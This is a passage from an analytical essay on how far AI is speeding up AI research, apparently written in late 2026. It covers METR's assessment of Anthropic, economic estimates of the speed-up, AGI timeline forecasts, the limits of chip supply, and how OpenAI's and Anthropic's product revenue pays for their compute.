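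### From lines of code to faster progress

Anthropic's own figures look more dramatic. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. On a recurring test in which each new model must make training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*. The speed-up on this one checkable task thus grew about seventeenfold, while Anthropic's overall progress became perhaps twice as fast.

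Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a simple economic model to estimate how much eight times as much code would increase overall research output. The 8-fold increase applies to researchers who used to spend half their time coding and whom AI helps only with coding. If coding and other work contribute equally and each can partly replace the other, a researcher's output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. This result hardly changes if substituting one for the other is somewhat harder or easier. It changes more if the new code is needlessly long or barely useful, and Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times.

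Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reached a much higher figure by working backwards from the doubling. Larger training runs and better methods both contribute to progress. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better methods take both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for some error by using a range of two to three for methods, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times.

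Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve. Such self-reports are weak evidence on their own. In a 2025 METR trial that Kwa cites, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

### Faster researchers or more experiments

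Some of the gap between 2.5 and ten exists because Kwa's figure is several months older and covers only coding. But Cotra also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it probably did. If AI lets researchers produce ideas and code much faster, each chip that tests those ideas becomes more valuable, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to run more experiments.

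The table uses Greenblatt's estimates of what labour and compute contribute, and his estimate that two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods. "Extra" means beyond the earlier rate of growth.

| Speed-up of researchers | Extra compute for experiments | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | None | 1.7 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
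| 5.3 times | None | 2.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

Overall progress could therefore double because researchers became much faster, or because they became moderately faster and Anthropic increased its computing power to match. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute for experiments can grow faster than compute for training. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Greenblatt's exponents would split METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for the extra experiments.

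Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company ran extra experiments, but chips may have been too scarce for it to follow those incentives fully. The division of credit also depends on what it means to credit AI. If Anthropic bought the extra experiments only because AI had made them worth running, the acceleration would not have happened without AI, and METR's 80% could be right in that sense. The two accounts still have different implications, because if Tadepalli is right, a company with excellent AI researchers and no additional chips would get much less of an acceleration than Anthropic did.

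AI labour also takes compute. Patel reports that among the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most, daily use rose from about $1,000 per researcher at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost about $1.75 million over 250 working days. A company that replaces researchers with AI has to divide its chips between running the agents and testing their ideas.

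### Other evidence

In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment avoids the bias that would arise if better researchers chose better tools. But the study covered one well-specified task, and because everyone had AI help, it measured only the gain from using a newer model.

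Anthropic uses a broader measure, the share of research that AI carries out, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as a figure the public could follow. According to Patel, Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is remarkable, but the share of work Claude leads may differ from its share of the progress. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else went at its old speed, the whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. So if AI has nearly doubled the pace, Claude must also be speeding up the other three quarters considerably.

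Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and organisational investment.

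A month later, DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true despite the apparent reversal, because if good ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. DeepMind's experience is also a reason to be cautious about using AI-written code as a measure of progress, since a company can hand most of its programming to AI without its models improving any faster.

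### Choosing which experiments to run

In a document that Kwa quotes, Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. Judgement matters because it determines how much a company learns from each experiment. Halving the number of experiments a researcher needs to reach a conclusion has much the same effect as doubling the supply of chips.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that better programming could not explain the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about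 every three months since December 2025.

If that advantage carried over to a whole company's research, it would have about as much effect as multiplying the company's compute for experiments by 2.3. Algorithmic progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast, by Greenblatt's formula. The study therefore weakens the argument that models only speed up the easy parts of research, and it is evidence that they have some of the judgement Patel's argument depends on. But real research programmes last months or years, and someone has to choose the tasks. Choosing efficient experiments on a given problem is also a different skill from recognising that the field has been working on the wrong problem.

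### Whether faster search can find a new paradigm

Someone who thinks a discovery is missing can accept all these measurements and still object that they concern the wrong kind of research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The current speedup comes mainly from people getting faster results in a research programme they had already chosen. Epoch AI suggests that much of the historical gain came from a handful of changes that matter more at larger scale. If so, a company could do ordinary tuning ten times as fast without finding the next such change much sooner.

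An automated search also needs a score, which affects what it finds. If the score is loss on unseen text, the search will favour better ways of predicting text, and a design that learned quickly from experience but predicted text slightly worse would look like a failure. A new design also usually starts at a disadvantage, because engineers have spent years tuning the old one. A search that kept only designs that immediately beat the current method might discard one that would beat it after more tuning.

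Cindy Wu raised a version of this objection, writing that defining good measures is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that some measures don't depend on any particular design. Researchers could count how many open mathematical problems a system solves, time how long it takes to master an unfamiliar video game, or test whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

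These would be good tests of a finished system, but not all of them would guide a search. Nearly every early design would fail to discover general relativity, so researchers would learn as little from comparing them as a model learns when all sixteen of its attempts at a task fail. The video game test is more useful because the number of hours needed can fall gradually. A company could instruct its AI researchers to reduce that number without requiring the result to resemble a language model. The objection therefore applies more strongly to searches that companies find convenient than to automated research in general.

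Wu also argued that progress depends on data and training tasks that somebody has to create. Patel replied that pretraining data has improved mainly through better filters and better ways of generating text, which AI researchers can handle without expertise in other fields. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it is less convincing for reinforcement learning in fields such as medicine or management, where someone first has to decide what counts as a good result.

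### Whether the improvement can sustain itself

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

A simplified calculation shows why the strength of the feedback matters. If each improvement in AI helps researchers make a further improvement a fifth as large, a 10% gain leads to another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, with the shrinking gains adding up to 12.5%. If each improvement led to another of the same size, progress would continue indefinitely, and if the next were larger, progress would keep accelerating. The real process also involves delays, and each new idea takes more effort to find, which is one of Naam's main reasons for doubt.

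Naam wrote this in September and listed the absence of visible acceleration among the reasons. METR's assessment has weakened that point, at least for Anthropic. In November, Naam used different evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the length of the tasks that AI can complete in real work. One widely used extrapolation from benchmarks implied that by September the best models would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length OpenAI measured inside the company and 177 times Google's figure, which would put the measured lengths at about twelve and nine minutes.

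Benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work, so some gap is to be expected, and METR shares part of the concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds, in the rest of its title, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But a low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap and researchers can recognise a good result. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Some real tasks may also be impossible or so badly described that even a perfect worker would fail at them. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence that AI can't yet replace a researcher than that it can't greatly speed up a research team. Naam also notes that Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published comparable data.

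Cotra and Naam both think that ideas get harder to find as progress continues, so even a constant pace requires ever more research. Cotra expects better AI to supply the extra research and possibly much more, while Naam doubts that it will supply enough. A single doubling of Anthropic's pace is consistent with both views, particularly if the company's compute was growing at the same time.

A company could distinguish them by holding one research group's compute and human staff constant for a year or two while letting the group use each new model it produced. The fixed compute would have to include what the AI agents use, because otherwise faster progress might come from more chips rather than more capable models. If each doubling in training efficiency came sooner than the one before, the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. If each took longer even though the models doing the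 research had improved, Naam would be right about the present kind of system.

The objection about new paradigms needs another test, since a group could become steadily more efficient while still using the transformer. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2015, give it the compute of that time and ask it to improve machine translation. Douglas's claim would look much stronger if the model arrived at something like the transformer, and the objection would look much stronger if it produced only better-tuned versions of the older networks. The researchers would have to filter the text very carefully, because a single later page could reveal the answer, and a model trained on less text might be too weak to be a fair substitute for today's models. More direct evidence would be a new design, proposed by an AI system without a hint from its users, that increased its advantage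 over the transformer as both grew or learned unfamiliar games in about as many hours as people do.

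## How the answer changes forecasts

Forecasters who think steady improvement is enough can extend trends in compute and ability. Those who think a discovery is missing have to guess how many discoveries the field still needs and how often researchers make them. Whether this second method gives much later dates depends largely on how fast research goes.

### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project, the group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts mainly by extending trends. For a long time it relied on METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The group extends the trend in this measure to the point where a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

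In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. He had also cut the horizon he thought necessary, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In a rough calculation, these two choices change the forecast by about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so reaching one year of work takes 9.3 doublings, or 3.1 years at four months each. Reaching three years takes 10.9 doublings, or five years at 5.5 months each. The group's own model gives earlier dates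 partly because it allows the doublings to speed up.

By August the group had lost some confidence in this measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace engineers, or whether any finite one would be. They added trends in companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

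The forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The April update moved the date earlier, and the August update changed it little. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted that assessment to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

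Their new forecasts estimate when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that the company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Extending the recent trend in models' research taste, their skill at choosing what to try, gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. These dates are close together, but much of the evidence comes from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

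None of these methods has a term for missing ideas, so a forecaster who uses them assumes that researchers will keep finding whatever the next step requires at about the recent rate. In 2025, Redwood Research thought that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough that broke the trend. A little over a year later, forecasters could forecast the same outcome by extending a trend. A breakthrough or many small gains may have bent the trend upwards, but forecasters could extend it without knowing which.

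### Waiting for discoveries

The other method needs a number of missing discoveries and a rate. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that AGI requires two discoveries, that researchers can begin on the second only after making the first, and that each takes five years on average. Suppose also that the chance of success is the same every year, however long people have been looking. The chance that both arrive in a given period is then:

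1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)

Here x is the period divided by the average wait. Over five years x is 1, and the chance is 26%. If automated research triples the rate of discovery, x rises to 3 and the chance to 80%. The table gives the chances for other numbers of discoveries.

| Missing discoveries | Chance of making them all within five years | Chance if research is three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 95% |
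| Two | 26% | 80% |
| Three | 8% | 58% |

People who disagree about whether ideas are missing can still agree about when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks nothing is missing, but is only 80% sure that present trends will reach AGI within five years, gives the same odds as someone who thinks two discoveries are missing and expects AI to triple the rate of discovery. Two people who both think two discoveries are missing may differ by 54 percentage points if only one of them expects AI to speed up research.

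If researchers could look for both discoveries at once instead of one after the other, the chances would be 40% and 90%. The calculation also assumes the tripled rate from the first day. In reality, the rate would rise gradually, if automated research helps with fundamental discoveries at all.

An average wait of five years for a fundamental advance is at least plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks leading to current models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning at run time in 2024. The gaps between these four average 4.7 years. But many critics would not count the last two as fundamental, which would leave only the seven-year gap between deep learning and the transformer.

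Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait for another advance as large as the transformer using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If nobody has matched an advance for T years, the chance that somebody will within the next y years is y/(T + y). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Astral Codex Ten predicts a shorter wait than these figures imply, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI will help them.

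The essay adds that a new design would catch up quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. If language models stopped improving, laboratories would try the alternatives they already knew about and continue from there. On this argument, the best forecast is to extend the present trend even if language models are not enough.

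This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that something is decades away because language models can't do it, but it is less convincing as a method of forecasting. The next advance as large as the transformer might have nothing to do with learning from few examples or learning on the job, in which case the gap in those abilities would remain. The alternatives already known to laboratories may also need years of tuning before they beat the transformer.

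### What surveys of experts show

The survey that sceptics cite most often is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its research community for a study of the field's future and received 475 responses. In the published summary, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

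The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* treats the survey result as a judgment about language models, though the question covered all current approaches. The wording also leaves it unclear whether "scaling up" includes the usual incremental gains. Hassabis, who expects some innovation to be necessary even if no big idea is missing, might have sided with the majority. Respondents gave no date, so someone who expected a new method in 2028 and someone who expected one in 2080 could have given the same answer.

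The sample was not random. About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies, about 20% were students, and just over half lived in North America. University researchers have less money at stake in scaling than company researchers, but also less experience with the results of the largest training runs. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% figure is probably based on answers from far fewer than 475 people.

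AAAI published the study in March 2025, before most of the progress in reasoning. Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that a language model might generate an answer and a symbolic program could check its logic. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits that description, since proof checkers verified it but did not come up with it. Symbolic methods therefore played a much smaller part than most respondents would have expected.

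A later survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, did ask for dates. Its panel consisted of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

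The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Combining the experts' two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, although this is a rough way to use medians.

These dates are similar to those from an older survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. It warns that small changes in the wording of a question produce very different answers, and that experts' knowledge of AI does not mean they have a track record of predicting AGI.

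Forecasters have a track record on shorter-term questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The 2026 panel also underestimated progress. It expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be three to four hours, but Mythos was already in that range before the survey closed.

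This record is a reason to trust trends over the next year or two. It has less bearing on whether a new discovery is needed, because Sutskever also expects models to keep improving. Some experts still think scaling is running out. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), a Stanford study concluded in November that scaling was hitting limits, although OpenAI's pretraining losses had been falling faster than before for most of the year.

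### Forecasts in late 2026

The best-known forecasts refer to different milestones, so their dates can't be compared directly. Digg reported Legg's figure, and The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's date.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | AGI, with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
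| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind researcher | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
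| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He argues that many people changed their forecasts after METR's assessment because they had failed to change them earlier.

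Hassabis forecasts an early date for AGI, but according to Transformer he also gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. These views are compatible because even odds on a missing idea need not delay a forecast much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing and trends lead to AGI within five years, a 25% chance that one discovery is missing and a 25% chance that two are. Using the invented numbers from the table of discoveries, the overall chance of AGI within five years is then 72%, or 94% if research triples in speed.

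Patel changed his forecast in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. He still thinks language models learn slowly, but he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then to overcome this weakness.

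Kokotajlo reasons in a similar way. In his discussion with Erdil, published on 27 November in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he said AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He thought progress would then probably accelerate, and limitations such as models' inefficient use of data would "melt away relatively quickly". Someone can therefore accept Sutskever's diagnosis of current models and still expect superintelligence within a few years.

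Erdil traces the disagreement to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the kind of intelligence explosion under discussion, this loop would continue without more chips or data and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years.

He still expects steady progress, including AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027. The first prediction would test the critics' case better if it specified how much practice the AI could have.

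### The limit on chip supply

The leading AI developers' compute can't keep growing at its present rate for long, because it is growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

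If two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates, their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the world's supply. They would reach this limit sooner if rivals grew as quickly, because the five developers with the most compute probably already had almost half of the total.

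Faster chip production could postpone the slowdown, but Epoch AI calculates that maintaining fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with better chips. Three doublings from about $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to about $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

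A slowdown would not stop progress. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years, newer chips would be better, and companies could keep improving their methods. How much a slowdown would delay AGI depends on which claim about scaling is true. The next table shows how slower growth in compute, starting today, would delay a milestone that would arrive in five years at present rates.

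| Yearly growth in compute | Wait if compute alone matters | Wait if better methods also add a factor of three a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 5 years | 5 years |
| Threefold | 6.3 years | 5.7 years |
| Twofold | 10 years | 6.9 years |

The last column is probably optimistic, because companies with fewer new chips can run fewer additional experiments, which may also slow the arrival of better methods. The delays would be shorter if the slowdown began in 2030 instead of today.

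If discoveries are missing, the size of the largest training run matters less than whether researchers can test their ideas. Scarce chips could still cause a long delay by limiting automated research. In the example with two missing discoveries, the chance of making both within five years falls from 80% to 59% if research becomes twice as fast instead of three times as fast.

A limit on scaling matters little to someone who expects a superhuman researcher in 2027, since the leading companies should still have room to grow until then. It matters more if that researcher arrives later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They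 expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay this, not counting any help from AI.

The two camps should also revise their forecasts differently if 2030 passes without AGI and growth in compute has slowed. Someone who relied on that growth should expect less progress in each later year than in the years before. Someone who expects AGI to come from discoveries that arrive at a steady rate has no such reason to become more pessimistic about the following five years.

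## Selling products to pay for research

A forecaster who extends the growth in compute assumes that somebody will pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic expect their customers to do so, partly through what they spend and partly by convincing investors that the business has a future. The reasoning is circular, in a way that the companies hope will work to their advantage:

- Frontier research needs more compute than donations and grants can buy.
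- Products bring in revenue, and growing revenue attracts investors.
- The money buys compute.
- Compute produces better models, which bring in more revenue.

If every step holds, a company that refuses to sell anything will fall behind in research as well as in business.

### From donations to products

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave only about $130 million. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investment and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It said that it would need to "invest billions of dollars" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

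OpenAI raised its first large sum on the promise of its research, because it had no commercial product yet. In June 2020 it began offering developers access to GPT-3. The company said in its announcement that commercial products were "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed".

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too raised hundreds of millions of dollars before it released Claude. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that commercial success "allows us to do research on frontier models" and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic thinks powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier. It therefore needs money to build frontier models, partly so that its safety researchers can study them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No.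 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned share offering, gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against the stockholders' financial interests.

Both companies are right that ordinary research funding is too small. OpenAI received less in total donations than the $216 million Z.ai spent on research compute in one year. The US National Science Foundation, which supports university research in most fields, had a budget of about $9 billion in 2024. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Sacra, a research site for investors.

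The money for research could come from sources other than AI products. A government could pay for it as a defence programme, and Google and Meta can fund their laboratories with advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company with such profits, so they have to sell something or keep persuading investors to wait for a return.

### Whether sales pay for the research

In 2025, sales paid for less than half of Anthropic's research compute. Epoch AI puts the company's revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at 40%. That left $1.8 billion, or 44% of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training. This share assumes that none of the $1.8 billion went to staff and other costs, which came to another $2.9 billion. Total expenses were $9.7 billion, so investors had to cover $5.2 billion. These figures are projections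 that The Information reported in December 2025, and the final accounts may differ.

OpenAI had more revenue and larger losses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and about half of its compute went to research and the rest to customers.

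The table's last column shows how much of its research compute each company could have paid for with the revenue left after paying for the compute that served customers. The figures for the two Chinese companies cover only part of the year.

| Company | Revenue | Compute for customers | Research compute | Share of research compute covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 44% |
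| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $8.2 billion | about $8.2 billion | about 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million | 11% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million | 10% |

OpenAI's 60% is a rough upper estimate. It combines figures from different leaks and leaves out every cost of serving customers except compute.

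Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which gives the results from the filing of 2 November.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
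|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating costs | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating result | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Compute here covers both research and serving customers, so in both quarters Anthropic's revenue more than paid for all the compute it used. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned about 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. The third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which cost the company no cash. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

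Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. The loss is a poor measure of research funding because most of it is an accounting charge for notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grew because the company had become more valuable.

Anthropic's sales now pay for its current research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had used a net total of about $10 billion of investors' money since it was founded, roughly what it now spends on compute in a quarter. Most of the capital is for chips and data centres that Anthropic does not yet have.

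OpenAI probably still needs investors to cover part of its current costs. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a Financial Times report from August that put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion, up 35% since the start of the quarter. That implies a rate of about $30 billion in early July. Unless sales rose extraordinarily fast in the autumn, revenue for the whole year will be less than the compute bill, and OpenAI also has to pay its staff.

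Sales also help both companies raise capital. In late May, when its revenue was growing fastest, Anthropic raised $65 billion, almost twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Tully reports that the share offering could bring in another $100 billion. Companies without products also attract investors, but raise much less.

### Turning money into compute and back into revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic have spent heavily to expand their compute. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing capacity grew even faster, by about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work with the same power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s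 compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each company's computing capacity at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The estimates include capacity used for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
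| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI, since the ranges for their compute overlap almost completely. OpenAI had to rent its chips with money from customers and investors, while DeepMind's parent company allocated compute to it.

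Companies don't always get the same amount of compute for the same money. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet by Epoch AI's estimates it had 68% as much capacity at the end of the year. It may have added most of its chips late in the year, and it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which can be cheaper than Nvidia's. The comparison is uncertain, partly because the estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors.

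The price of compute also depends on the length of the contract. Anthropic told investors that compute on short-term contracts currently costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Short-term contracts accounted for about $5 billion of its compute spending in the third quarter, roughly half the total. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of every additional dollar of revenue went on compute.

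It is less certain that a better model will bring in more revenue. The Financial Times credited the launch of GPT-5.6 in July with reviving OpenAI's sales after a slow start to the year. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has said that even consumers switch immediately when a new Opus model comes out, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. But the same Financial Times report focused on Anthropic's best model, which was struggling to attract users while cheaper models did well. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

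Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% over that period. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to users disliking several of its Opus models while OpenAI's models were impressive. Yet by METR's assessment, Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. Customers compare models and prices across companies, so a company can make excellent progress in research and still lose sales to a competitor.

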